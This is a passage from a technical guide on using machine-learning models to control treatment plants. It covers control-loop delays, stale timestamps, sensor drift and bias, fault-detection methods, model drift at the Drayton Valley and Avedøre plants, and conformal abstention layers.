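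The model can therefore use feedback to follow the daily rise and fall in load, but not to correct a surge that passes in 20 minutes. If engineers tuned it to react more strongly to such surges, the ammonium concentration would probably start to swing up and down. A model that forecasts the load from the incoming flow can act before the surge shows up in the ammonium readings. But if the forecast is wrong, the model still needs the analyser's delayed reading to correct the error.

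In direct-control mode, the model's delay would be part of the oxygen control loop. If the model set a new blower speed every 10 minutes, the delay would be far above the 105-second limit for holding oxygen steady at this crossover frequency.

Edge computing can keep a control loop stable when the sensor is fast and the network is slow. Suppose a pressure sensor reports every 0.1 seconds, and inference and the PLC scan take 0.05 seconds each. The total delay is 0.2 seconds if the model runs on site. If a round trip to a data centre adds 0.4 seconds, the total rises to 0.6 seconds, which is over the limit for the pressure loop. A utility could also leave the pressure loop in the PLC and let the model supply only the setpoint, and the round trip would then matter much less.

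CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of operational technology, and that this matters more when the AI actively controls a process. Partly for this reason, it advises utilities to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. That advice works for slow processes, but human approval can't solve a timing problem in a pressure loop, because a person who has to approve each command will usually add more delay than the model did.

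### Average delay, worst case and jitter

An average can hide the delays that cause trouble. Suppose a model that runs once a second takes 0.2 seconds on most runs, but 3 seconds on one run in a thousand. Its average is 0.203 seconds, well within the limit for the pressure loop. But at 86,400 runs a day, about 86 results a day arrive far too late.

Variation in delay is called jitter, and it can disrupt a controller even when no single result is very late. The integral term in a PID loop multiplies each error by the time since the last update and adds up the results. If the program uses a fixed interval of one second but the real gap is sometimes three, the sum is wrong.

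Fusion research, where controllers work in microseconds (µs), accounts for delay more strictly than most water projects need to, but the same distinctions apply. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) sets out a delay budget for a model that feeds a plasma controller. Over 1,715 simulated results, the median was 91.6 µs, 99% took no more than 108.1 µs, and the longest took 116.6 µs. These are design values, not hardware measurements, and the network message caused all the variation. The budget counts the 128 µs needed to collect the data separately from computing and transport. A supplier's "latency" figure for a water plant may also leave out data collection, which in the ammonium example would omit 600 of the 661 seconds.

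In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), a team working on the MAST-U fusion experiment rejected one way of running its neural network because the inference times were "long and jittery". The rejected software also requested memory while it ran, which can cause unpredictable pauses. Its replacement reserved all its memory before the first inference. An edge computer at a water plant can pause similarly when it installs updates, writes to a full disk or slows down in a hot cabinet. CISA advises utilities to test AI systems for latency as they would any new OT system. Such a test is most useful if it includes these conditions and compares both the longest and the average delay with what the control loop can tolerate.

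### Old data that looks current

A command can be within every permitted range and still be wrong because it is based on an outdated measurement. Suppose the link to the ammonium analyser fails at 2 a.m., when the load is low, and the SCADA server keeps the last value. At 8 a.m. the model still receives that value and writes a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L, which would have been reasonable at 2 a.m. but is now wrong. A range check accepts it because 0.8 mg/L is the lowest value allowed.

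Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If a controller at a remote site stores its readings while the radio link is down and sends them all when the link returns, the last reading to arrive may not be the last one measured. The same can happen with commands. The edge computer may send a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L and then, after a new reading, one of 2.0 mg/L. If the network delays the first message until after the second and the PLC applies whichever arrives last, the plant ends up with the older setpoint of 0.8 mg/L.

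A timestamp helps only if it records when the sample was taken. Many systems can instead stamp a value when the server receives it, which makes a 10-minute-old sample look new. The model may then match ammonium from 10:00 with flow from 10:10 and learn or apply the wrong relation. Timestamps will also be an hour off if nobody adjusted the device clock for summer time.

Using the wrong timestamps can also make a model look better in testing than it will be in use. If the historian stores each ammonium result under its sampling time, a developer can easily give the model the result of the 10:00 sample for its 10:00 decision, even though that result would not have arrived yet in live operation. The test has to use only data the edge computer would have had at each moment.

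The analyser should record when it took each sample, and every later step should pass on that time unchanged. The edge computer can then calculate the age of each input before it runs the model. It can also number its commands so that the PLC can ignore any that arrive out of order. Each command should carry an expiry time based on the oldest input the model needs, and the PLC should not use the command after that time. A heartbeat can't replace this check, because it only shows that the edge computer is running, not that its data is recent.

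Expiry times depend on the edge computer's clock and the PLC's clock agreeing. If the PLC's clock is 10 minutes slow, the PLC will accept commands for 10 minutes too long. Regular synchronisation reduces this risk. Alternatively, the edge computer can send the age of the data in seconds, and the PLC can use its own timer to add the time since the command arrived. This avoids comparing two clocks but misses any transmission delay between the two machines.

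The utility also has to choose how long a command stays valid. In the running example, the sample behind a valid setpoint is regularly up to 661 seconds old, so a 10-minute limit would regularly reject good commands. A 15-minute limit allows normal operation, but the command expires if the analyser misses one sample. To tolerate one missed sample, the limit would have to exceed 1,261 seconds, or about 21 minutes, and the tank would then run longer on an old setpoint whenever the analyser failed.

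A model can also take the age of its data into account. The Avedøre simulator receives the last observed value of each variable and the time since that observation, which matters because some of the plant's valve-position records have gaps of up to 21 days. The model can learn to rely less on old readings, but it may not do so correctly in a situation it hasn't seen. The expiry check in the PLC is still necessary because it works the same way whatever the model has learned.

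## Faulty sensors and what a model does with them

A reading can be recent and correctly timestamped and still be wrong. Wastewater coats probes with bacteria, grease and hair, and a fouled probe can give plausible but false values for weeks. *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities* (Samuelsson, 2021) reports interviews with eight engineers, managers and technicians at Swedish utilities, several of whom asked how far they could trust an online value. An operator may remember that a probe is overdue for cleaning, but a model can use that information only if it is included in the inputs.

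### Six kinds of fault

| Fault | What happens to the reading | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It differs from the true value by a constant amount | A technician calibrates the analyser against a wrong sample |
| Drift | Its error grows slowly | Fouling builds up on the probe |
| Frozen value | It stays the same while the water changes | A blocked sample line leaves old water in the analyser |
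| Spike | It jumps briefly and then returns | An air bubble passes the probe |
| Dropout | No value arrives | A remote site loses its radio signal or power |
| Excess noise | It scatters more than usual | Bubbles from the aerators keep hitting the probe |

Real faults often combine several of these. Samuelsson cites work in which air bubbles both scattered turbidity readings and shifted them away from the true value.

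### Drift and failures in practice

Biofilm, a layer of bacteria that grows on wet surfaces, was the most common cause of wrong readings in Samuelsson's experiments at Stockholm's treatment plants. At the Bromma plant, his team mounted two oxygen probes next to reference probes that staff cleaned by hand, and compared them for seven months. Compressed air cleaned all the probes automatically every two hours, but biofilm still grew on the test probes.

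In summer the optical probe, which measures oxygen by its effect on a fluorescent coating, was off by 0.3 mg/L in less than a week. In winter the membrane probe, an electrochemical type, took more than 60 days to reach the same error. The season explains part of that difference, because both probes fouled faster in summer. In the earlier test periods, the optical probe's error also grew faster after the first 10 to 14 days, so each day of delay beyond that point could add more error than an earlier day. Samuelsson describes a fixed cleaning interval of one or two weeks as common practice. That interval would have been too long for the optical probe in summer and shorter than necessary for the membrane probe in winter.

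The direction of the error is hard to predict. At Bromma the optical probe read too high and the membrane probe mostly too low, but an earlier Swedish experiment found an optical probe reading 0.6 to 0.8 mg/L too low. Individual probes also differ. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes four electrochemical oxygen sensors that spent 17 days in the same tank of water at a constant temperature. They lost sensitivity by very different amounts, and one gave invalid readings some of the time. A correction for one probe may therefore be wrong for the probe beside it.

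Ammonium sensors have a worse reputation than oxygen probes, but there is less data on the size of their errors. In *Analysis of integrated hard and soft sensors for process control and monitoring*, Cecconi (2020) studied ammonium probes at a full-scale plant. The probes were ion-selective, meaning they measure a voltage across a membrane. Fouling made them read too low. Potassium and sodium also interfered, especially at low ammonium concentrations, so the probes were least accurate in the range that matters for effluent. At Bromma, the online readings of incoming ammonium drifted from weekly laboratory averages until staff recalibrated the sensor, and similar drifts followed.

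Some sensors also fail outright. Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues kept 12 pH sensors in treated urine for up to two years (*Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, 2018). Of four prototypes, one failed within a day, two failed after about three and five months, and one lasted the whole experiment. The commercial sensors mostly kept working but drifted. After a year without recalibration, the best type could show pH 7.4 at a true pH of 7, and two other types could show 8.3. Treated urine is much harsher than ordinary wastewater, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a typical plant.

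### How feedback hides a fault

A control loop holds the reading at its target, and the true value can be somewhere else. Suppose the ammonium analyser in the running example reads 1 mg/L too low. If *b* is the bias, here −1 mg/L, then:

reading = true value + b

Suppose for now that a conventional controller with integral action sets the oxygen setpoint. It keeps adjusting the setpoint until the reading equals the 2 mg/L target. At that point:

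true value = target − b = 2 − (−1) = 3 mg/L

When the fault appears, the ammonium reading drops from 2 to 1 mg/L. The controller lowers the oxygen setpoint, so the bacteria remove less ammonium and the true concentration rises until the reading is back at 2 mg/L. The screen then shows the plant on target, but the effluent contains 50% more ammonium than it should.

This result assumes that the blowers have enough air for the load and that the setpoint stays within its limits. A rough calculation suggests that it would. Standard process models include a term for ammonium like the one for oxygen used earlier, so the removal rate varies as:

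NH / (1 + NH) × DO / (0.4 + DO)

The ammonium constant of 1 mg/L is an assumption, and it varies between plants. For the same load and the same bacteria, raising ammonium from 2 to 3 mg/L lets the oxygen setpoint fall from 2.0 to about 1.1 mg/L, well above the 0.8 mg/L limit. The blowers then use less electricity, so the fault looks like an energy saving.

The opposite bias would be easier to notice. If the analyser read 1 mg/L too high, the controller would raise the oxygen setpoint to its 2.5 mg/L limit. By the same calculation, the true ammonium would fall only to about 1.8 mg/L, so the screen would show 2.8 mg/L with the setpoint stuck at its maximum. Fouling made Cecconi's ammonium probes read too low, which is the error that feedback conceals.

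A learned controller may have no integral action. Suppose the model has learned to lower the oxygen setpoint by 0.6 mg/L for each 1 mg/L drop in the ammonium reading. With the same faulty analyser, the tank would settle at a true ammonium value of about 2.3 mg/L, a reading of 1.3 mg/L and an oxygen setpoint of about 1.6 mg/L. The effluent would be cleaner than under integral action, and the unusually low reading would give the operator a clue to the fault. But the same model would leave a lasting error after a real change, such as colder water. A model with many inputs is harder to predict, because a false ammonium value alongside correct flow and temperature values may be a combination absent from its training data.

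The oxygen probe can be wrong in the same way. In Samuelsson's example, a probe that reads 0.5 mg/L too low makes the controller hold 2.5 mg/L of oxygen while the screen shows 2.0. An outer loop that follows ammonium partly corrects this by lowering the oxygen setpoint. No other loop corrects the ammonium analyser, so in the running example it should be checked most often.

A hidden fault often shows up in other signals. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on heating and ventilation in which a control loop masked the signs of a sensor fault or moved them elsewhere. In the aeration tank, these signs appear in the oxygen setpoint and the air flow.

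Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, simulated sensor bias at Stockholm's Henriksdal plant, where a conventional ammonium controller sets the oxygen setpoints. They tested 57 selected combinations of biases in five sensors and daily load patterns, out of 2,187 possible. Variations in flow, an ammonium sensor reading 1 mg/L too low and a solids sensor reading 500 mg/L too low reduced the energy efficiency of aeration by 7% to 25%. Efficiency here means ammonium removed per unit of aeration, so it can fall even when the blowers supply less air. The team chose 1 mg/L as a reasonable error because they knew of no measured estimate of bias in ammonium sensors.

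### Checks on a single signal

The simplest check is a range check, which rejects values that the process or the instrument can't produce, such as a negative ammonium concentration. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. If ammonium in a large tank never changes by more than 1 mg/L in 10 minutes, a jump from 2 to 9 mg/L is probably a spike. The limit has to allow for the fastest real change, which may occur during a storm.

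A frozen-value test checks for readings that vary too little. Readings from most working instruments fluctuate slightly even in steady water, so six identical samples in a row are suspicious. The test has to count new samples and ignore repeated polls, because in the running example SCADA collects each analyser result about ten times. A working analyser at the bottom of its range may also show the same value all night.

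Ohmura and colleagues report that simple checks like these work fairly well for spikes, stuck readings and out-of-range values. They don't catch the analyser that reads 1 mg/L too low, because its readings are in range, change at a normal rate and fluctuate as usual.

### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can reveal a bias, but two readings alone don't show which sensor is wrong. With three sensors, a controller can use the median, or middle value. If three ammonium analysers read 2.0, 2.1 and 1.0 mg/L, the median is 2.0, while the faulty reading lowers the average to 1.7.

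Median selection fails if two sensors go wrong together, as identical sensors in the same water often do. If two fouled analysers read 1.0 and 1.1 mg/L and the clean one reads 2.0, the median is 1.1 and the controller ignores the only correct reading. In the urine experiment, sensors of the same type drifted in the same direction by similar amounts. Ohmura and colleagues considered recalibrating when two matching sensors differed by 0.1 pH units. Their readings first differed by that much after 79 to 309 days, depending on the sensor type, and by then both sensors were already off by more than 0.1.

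In one comparison, two different types of sensor gave a better warning. A utility that pays for redundant sensors should therefore prefer ones that work on different principles, and should clean them on different days so that they aren't all equally fouled.

### Residuals and cumulative sums

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements, so it can serve as a second opinion without a second analyser. For ammonium, it might use the incoming flow, temperature, air flow and oxygen. The residual is the difference between the measurement *y* and the estimate *ŷ*:

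r<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>

When the fault begins, the analyser reads 1 mg/L, an accurate soft sensor estimates 2 mg/L and the residual is −1 mg/L. Feedback then brings the reading back to its target of 2 mg/L, but the estimate rises to 3 mg/L, so the residual is still −1 mg/L.

Soft sensors are rarely that accurate. The Avedøre simulator had a typical ammonium error of 0.82 mg/L, but that was over long forecasts, which are harder than estimating the present value. With errors of that size, a single residual of −1 is weak evidence of a fault, but a long run of negative residuals is good evidence.

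The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence. For an instrument that may be reading too low, it is:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> − r<sub>t</sub> − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops small errors from adding up, and engineers often set it to half the bias they want to detect. A second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, tests for readings that are too high.

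With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4 mg/L, an average residual of −1 adds 0.5 to the sum at every sample, so the sum passes 4 at the ninth sample, after about 90 minutes. If the soft sensor's errors were independent from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.82 mg/L, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every two weeks. Doubling *h* would delay detection to nearly three hours and, under the same assumption, make false alarms very rare. False alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests, because a soft sensor can be wrong in the same direction for hours, for example during a storm.

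Slow drift takes longer to detect. If the analyser's error grows by 0.1 mg/L a day, the average residual doesn't exceed the allowance until the fifth day. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes about 18 hours after that. A smaller allowance would detect the drift sooner but would also let more of the soft sensor's ordinary errors accumulate.

A large residual means only that the sensor reading and the model's estimate disagree. In *A neural network approach for on-line fault detection of nitrogen sensors*, Caccavale, Iamarino and colleagues (2010) trained two neural networks on fault-free data and used their residuals to detect faults. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a sensor fault from a process disturbance that the networks don't cover. It can still warn staff to investigate.

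Samuelsson's team avoided some of this ambiguity by disturbing the sensor instead of the process. The burst of air that cleans an oxygen probe briefly raises its reading, and fouling can change how quickly the reading responds. The team used this response to detect errors above 1 mg/L in the optical probe, but it did not reveal errors of up to 0.8 mg/L in the membrane probe. A damaged membrane did produce a distinctive double peak. A puncture barely changed the membrane probe's average error, so comparing readings alone could easily have missed the damage.

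### Patterns across several signals

Principal component analysis (PCA) checks many signals together. It uses normal plant data to find the few combinations of signals that account for most of the variation. For example, flow, ammonium load and air flow may all rise each morning. PCA then reconstructs each new set of readings from those combinations alone. The squared prediction error, Q, measures how badly the reconstruction fits:

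Q = Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̂<sub>i</sub>)²

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a reading, scaled so that different units are comparable, and x̂<sub>i</sub> is its reconstructed value. A second statistic, Hotelling's T², measures whether the readings follow the usual pattern but to an unusual degree, as they might on a day with very high load. In the running example, ammonium of 2 mg/L is normal and an oxygen setpoint of 1.1 mg/L may be too, but the combination is unusual at an ordinary load and could raise Q even though every signal is in range.

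Published results vary widely. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* tested PCA on five types of fault in a simulated plant. Accuracy reached 98.2%, and detection typically took less than 3.75 hours. Cecconi combined PCA with a neural network to monitor ammonium sensors. This method detected a wrong calibration within a few hours and fouling drift in one day.

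In a building ventilation system, by contrast, ordinary PCA flagged only 111 of 1,032 samples (10.76%) from a temperature sensor with simulated drift. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) reports that this method detected the drift only in the last tenth of a two-day test, while a version that used knowledge of the equipment detected it on the first day. The percentage is low partly because it counts every sample from the start of the drift, when the error was close to zero. For slow faults, the size of the error at detection is more informative than the share of samples flagged.

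*Ammonium Sensor Fault Detection in Wastewater Treatment Plants* uses that measure, along with the time to detection and the amount of ammonium released before the alarm. The amount released is probably the most useful to a utility. At a plant the size of San Jacinto Valley, which treats 26,500 m³ a day, an unnoticed excess of 1 mg/L releases an extra 26.5 kg of ammonium a day.

Detection figures also mean little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. At one sample every 10 minutes, a check that wrongly flags 1% of normal samples produces 1.4 false alarms a day for each sensor. Bromma has 30 oxygen sensors, so it would get about 43 a day, enough for staff to start ignoring them. An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem, because test data usually contain far more faults than a working plant.

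Setting the threshold well requires examples of both normal and faulty readings, and plants rarely label either. Samuelsson proposes using maintenance records to identify data from newly cleaned sensors, which then define each sensor's normal state. He also found that simple detection methods often did about as well as more advanced ones. One of the advanced methods, Gaussian process regression, estimates a signal and its uncertainty. *Gaussian process regression for monitoring and fault detection applications* reports that the usual way of fitting it was not robust enough for monitoring treatment plants. For most utilities, it makes sense to start with range, rate and frozen-value checks, then add a cumulative sum on a well-tested residual, and add PCA only if those miss important faults.

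### What to do with a suspect reading

Detecting a faulty sensor helps only if the rest of the system receives the result. Each value should carry a quality flag, such as good, uncertain, bad or estimated, from the instrument through the PLC and SCADA to the edge computer and the historian. Any result calculated from several inputs should take the worst flag among them. If the historian stores a bad reading without its flag, that reading may end up in the training data for the next model.

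The flag should also show when an instrument is under maintenance. At the Veas plant in Norway, where Bøhn and colleagues modelled a pilot reactor, cleaning took about an hour roughly once a day, and the sensors kept sending meaningless values throughout. Cleaning had no fixed schedule, so the team had to use the pressure readings to work out when it had happened, which a maintenance flag would have recorded directly.

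The edge computer's response then depends on the fault. For a single spike, it can hold its previous output until the next good sample, unless the command expires first.

For a longer dropout, the system can replace the reading with an estimate from a soft sensor and flag the value as estimated. The estimate needs its own time limit, based on how quickly it loses accuracy without the real instrument. Some models cope fairly well with missing inputs. When Simethy and colleagues removed sensors from the recent history that their Avedøre simulator uses, its error rose by at most 10%. The simulator receives a marker showing which values are missing, so it doesn't have to treat a filled-in value as a measurement. But this test measured forecasting error, and a controller that acts on its own estimates for hours could still move the plant in the wrong direction.

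Suspected drift needs a different response because the instrument is still sending values and the soft sensor may be what is wrong. The edge computer can flag the reading as uncertain, keep the setpoint within a narrower range and prompt staff to take a laboratory sample. In the running example, the reading will jump from 2 to 3 mg/L when a technician corrects the analyser. The controller should move the setpoint gradually, and the rate check should not reject the corrected value as a spike.

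If an essential input is bad and no reliable estimate exists, the system should reject the inference, and the PLC should switch to its fallback control. A model can also decline to recommend an action. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) adds a decision layer that abstains when it can't statistically support a proposed change to aeration or dosing. One check simulates the same plan with the time divided into different steps and looks for conflicting results. In offline tests, this stopped 93 of 187 cases in which the system would have wrongly approved a plan as safe with respect to nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The other 94 passed, so abstention reduces the risk of a bad recommendation but can't replace limits in the PLC.

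### Filled gaps and dependent soft sensors

Software often fills gaps in a record automatically, which can hide a dropout. Suppose the ammonium analyser stops at 06:00 with a reading of 1.5 mg/L and returns at 10:00 with 1.7. In between, the true value rises steadily to 4 mg/L at 08:00 and falls again. If the historian draws a straight line across the gap, the record shows 1.6 mg/L at 08:00, and the four-hour average is 1.6 instead of 2.8. The record looks complete, and a frozen-value test doesn't detect the problem because the filled values change slightly from one sample to the next.

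A model trained on such records underestimates the morning peak. Simethy and colleagues avoided filling gaps with the last known value for a similar reason. They argue that, with so many values missing at Avedøre, doing so would have introduced "false regularity" into the data.

Filling gaps in sensor data can be reasonable when preparing it for training, if the flags are kept. The Veas team got the best results when they interpolated only the nitrate values that the model had to predict and left its inputs alone. Interpolated inputs are unsuitable for testing a controller because they depend on the first good value after the gap, which would not yet be available in live operation.

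Soft sensors can also conceal a fault because developers usually train them to reproduce a real instrument's readings. If the ammonium analyser read 1 mg/L too low throughout the training period, the soft sensor learned to estimate the true value minus 1 mg/L. When the true value is 3 mg/L, both give 2 mg/L and the residual is zero. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that either is right.

A soft sensor that uses the analyser's own recent readings as inputs tends to follow the analyser as it drifts, because the best estimate of the next reading is often close to the last one. When the Veas team estimated present nitrate from other measurements, they withheld past nitrate readings so that the model couldn't repeat them. A soft sensor meant to check an instrument needs the same restriction. Its training data should also come from laboratory samples, or from periods shortly after someone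 cleaned and calibrated the instrument.

A soft sensor based on known biology depends less on past readings but introduces other errors. When ammonium runs out in an aeration tank, the oxygen reading can rise in a recognisable ramp, which a soft sensor can use as a sign that treatment is complete. *Unveiling the immoral ramp feature of dissolved oxygen signals* finds eight other possible causes of the same ramp in a standard process model and recommends combining several features. *Monitoring the performance of soft sensors used in WWTPs* proposes a separate monitor that uses logical rules to decide whether each estimate is acceptable for its purpose. The test case is a soft sensor for nitrogen in a 500-litre pilot plant, with a real nitrogen sensor in the same tank for comparison.

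All these checks are designed for accidental faults. Someone who falsifies readings can make them look like an ordinary fault or normal operation, so the checks may miss them. A utility also needs to secure its instruments and networks, and to keep taking laboratory samples that don't depend on them.

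## Changing plant conditions, model updates and remote access

A model can write a wrong setpoint even when every sensor reads correctly, if the plant no longer behaves as it did when engineers collected the training data. This loss of accuracy is called model drift. Utilities usually correct it by installing a newer version of the model, and the vendor that supplies it often wants a network connection to the plant. Correcting drift therefore exposes a utility to bad updates and intruders.

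### Correct readings and a wrong setpoint

*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs stop resembling the training data, from concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the predicted quantity changes. At a wastewater plant, a storm that triples the flow causes data drift, while a factory discharge that slows the bacteria causes concept drift. Concept drift is harder to notice because flow, temperature and oxygen may all look normal.

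Suppose such a discharge makes the bacteria in the running example 20% less active. Ammonium would then be about 5 mg/L instead of 2 mg/L at an oxygen setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, according to the rough calculation from the faulty-analyser example. Raising the setpoint to its 2.5 mg/L limit would lower ammonium only to about 4.1 mg/L. A model trained only on data from before the discharge would still predict 2 mg/L.

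Cold water also slows the bacteria, so a model trained only on summer data will overestimate how much ammonium they can remove in winter. A storm dilutes the ammonium but pushes water through the tank faster, which leaves less time for treatment. Equipment also changes as it ages, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives as a cause of drift, or when a utility replaces worn air diffusers with better ones. In setpoint-writing mode, the PLC's oxygen loop compensates for most of that change, but a direct-control model would have to relearn how much oxygen each blower speed supplies. Managers can also change the ammonium target, and if they lower it from 2 to 1 mg/L, the old model will still control to 2 mg/L.

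Conditions at a drinking-water plant depend heavily on the river that supplies it. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a Canadian plant that draws clear, cold water from under the ice in winter. The spring thaw raises the river's flow, turbidity and organic matter, and rain and mountain snowmelt bring further surges in early summer. No sensor measures some causes of changing conditions, such as a change in farming upstream or a fire in town that suddenly raises demand.

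### What plant records leave out

Normal operation produces few examples of emergencies, and CISA lists safety-related edge cases among the data that are hard to capture. Two years of 10-minute samples make 105,120 rows, and a six-hour toxic discharge accounts for 36 of them, or 0.03%. A model trained to minimise average error can fit those rows poorly with almost no increase in that error. The test data may contain no such event, in which case a good test score does not show how the model would handle one.

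The records also reflect past control decisions. Operators and conventional controllers add air when ammonium is high, so the records contain many hours with both high air flow and high ammonium. A model based only on correlations can therefore wrongly predict that adding air raises ammonium. Its forecasts may be good while the old controller still sets the air flow, because the pattern continues. If the model chose the setpoint itself, it would cut the air when ammonium was high and more air was needed.

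A large dataset can still contain few different actions. The plant in Janjua and colleagues' study records data every second, which gives over 31 million rows a year, but operators typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day, so a year of data holds at most a few hundred dose changes. Janjua and colleagues cite a building-ventilation project that avoided training on operator data for this reason.

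The missing actions may be the ones that appear to save the most energy. Simethy and colleagues tested 27 low-oxygen plans on a standard simulated wastewater plant, which they used as the reference for their learned simulator. Seventeen plans exceeded the nitrous oxide limit, but the learned simulator had classed 15 of those as safe. The safe plans had a median energy saving of 2.41%, while savings among the unsafe ones reached 7.02%. A program that used the learned simulator to find the biggest saving would therefore tend to choose a plan wrongly classed as safe.

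### Three months of change at Drayton Valley

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a water plant changes after a model is trained. The study used a membrane-filtration pilot at the treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. Its reinforcement-learning agent only predicted sensor readings and did not control the plant.

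The team wanted to choose the agent's learning rate, which sets how far it changes its weights after each new observation. An agent adapts too slowly to changing conditions if the rate is too low and reacts to noise if it is too high. Because testing rates on a working plant is slow and can be risky, the team built dynamics models, which imitate the plant based on its records, and tested the rates on those.

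The records covered more than two years, with 480 channels sampled every second. After dropping channels that were constant or mostly missing, the team kept 142 features. The agent predicted membrane pressure, incoming water temperature and incoming turbidity. For each one it estimated a weighted sum of future readings *o*:

G<sub>t</sub> = Σ γ<sup>k</sup> · o<sub>t+k+1</sub>, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

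In the first experiment, γ was 0.99, so a reading 100 seconds ahead had about 37% of the weight of the next reading. The agent was mostly predicting the next few minutes.

The team compared four dynamics models on one week of data. Two were neural networks, one of them recurrent, which means it carries memory from step to step. Both networks predicted the next second, then used that prediction as input for the following second. The other two were nearest-neighbour models, which find the three most similar moments in the records and base their prediction on what followed. One measured similarity directly from the readings. The other, called the Laplacian model, used a learned measure that rates two states as similar if the plant tends to move quickly from one to the other.

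Each model then had to generate 30,000 steps, or more than eight hours of plant behaviour. The neural networks tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. The nearest-neighbour models produced realistic pressure curves, did less well on temperature and turbidity, and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. Because they only replay recorded states, they can't drift to impossible values, but they also can't show a condition that the plant has never recorded.

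The team tested only the Laplacian model under changed conditions. The test periods began in April, May and July 2023, one week, one month and three months after the training data ended. The team first compared a year of training data with a week, scoring the generated curves by their distance from the real ones after allowing for differences in timing. On one version of this score, averaged over the three periods, the year of data gave a 14% smaller distance for temperature but a 26% larger one for turbidity. For pressure, which amount of data did better depended on the version of the score. More history gave the model a wider range of behaviour but did not reliably make it more accurate.

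The other test concerned the learning rate for pressure predictions. The team trained the agent on six months of data and built the dynamics model from the next six. They then replayed the real readings from each test period. Low learning rates worked well in April, but the lowest did worse as the test period moved further from the training data and the agent needed to adapt more. In simulations with the dynamics model, rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 did best. This range reflected the general need to adapt, but it didn't match the real results for particular months. Starting the simulation from states that resembled the test month barely helped, even though this used readings that nobody would have before deployment.

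The study is good evidence that a plant can change enough in three months to affect a predictor, and that a year of records may not show how. It didn't test the safety of a controller, because the agent never moved a valve and its "online" test replayed stored data.

Janjua and colleagues had earlier found that an agent that kept learning in use predicted better than a frozen one. That may be a good reason to let an advisory forecast keep learning. But if a model writes setpoints and its weights change every second, engineers have no fixed version to test or restore.

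### Monitoring for drift

A utility can monitor a model's inputs or its errors. It can detect unusual inputs immediately, but it can only measure errors once the true value is known. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its method for handling drift. In the running example, staff can check a one-hour ammonium forecast against the analyser an hour later, but a laboratory result may take days.

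Input monitoring would detect the storm and the cold water, but it could miss the factory discharge. A cumulative sum of forecast errors would detect the discharge, though a faulty analyser could produce the same errors. A laboratory sample helps to distinguish the two causes. If it agrees with the analyser, the plant has probably changed, and if it doesn't, the analyser needs attention. Staff should also compare the model with the simplest forecast, that ammonium will stay at its current level, because a model that no longer beats this forecast is of little use.

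### Prediction intervals and abstention

A prediction interval gives a range for the true value instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a common way to calculate one from a model's past errors. Suppose an engineer takes 64 forecasts that were not used in training and ranks their errors by size. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, it has a 59/65 chance, or about 91%, of being no larger than the 59th smallest.

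If the 59th smallest error is 1.3 mg/L, an ammonium forecast of 1.5 mg/L becomes a range of 0.2 to 2.8 mg/L. The upper end is above the 2 mg/L target, so a cautious system would abstain from recommending less air.

The 91% coverage depends on future errors resembling the 64 past ones. After the factory discharge, the model still forecasts 2 mg/L, with a range of 0.7 to 3.3, while the true value is 5. The range does not widen until someone recalibrates it. The 91% is also an average over many possible sets of 64 forecasts, and the coverage from any one set could easily be 85% or 95%.

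Simethy and colleagues' decision layer uses similar thresholds to test the advice of their wastewater simulator. It compares each plan with 64 periods of plant data and measures how unusual the recent conditions are and how unusual the planned actions would be under those conditions. If the combined score is above the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the layer treats the plan as unfamiliar. It then abstains, or reopens the plan if a further check finds the plan's scores normal. For a familiar plan, it repeats the simulation in segments that begin at large changes in aeration or inflow. If one of these runs crosses the safety limit, the layer rejects the plan and shows the operator which change caused the conflict.

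In one simulated case, the original forecast of nitrous oxide peaked at 0.0426, below the limit of 0.0465. Restarting the calculation when the aeration changed raised the forecast peak to 0.0549. The reference simulator gave a peak of 0.0599, which is also above the limit, so the rejection was correct.

The team also replayed records from two Danish plants without controlling either. At Avedøre, accepting every familiar plan gave an unsafe acceptance rate of 26.6%, and adding the segment check cut it to 4.7%. At Agtrup, the same check cut the rate from 8.3% to zero, and reopening some unfamiliar plans raised overall acceptance from 54.2% to 62.5% without accepting any unsafe ones. But the segment check's performance depends on the forecast length. In the simulated plant, it stopped about half of the unsafe approvals with 16-step forecasts but none of the 194 with 24-step forecasts.

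The layer's coverage guarantees depend on the calibration periods being representative of future operation. Simethy and colleagues warn that changed conditions, sensor drift and process changes can make them unrepresentative, and that calibrating on 64 periods leaves the thresholds uncertain. The segment check can also fail because every run uses the same simulator. If the bacteria have slowed and the simulator doesn't reflect this, the runs can all give the same wrong answer.

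### A model update, step by step

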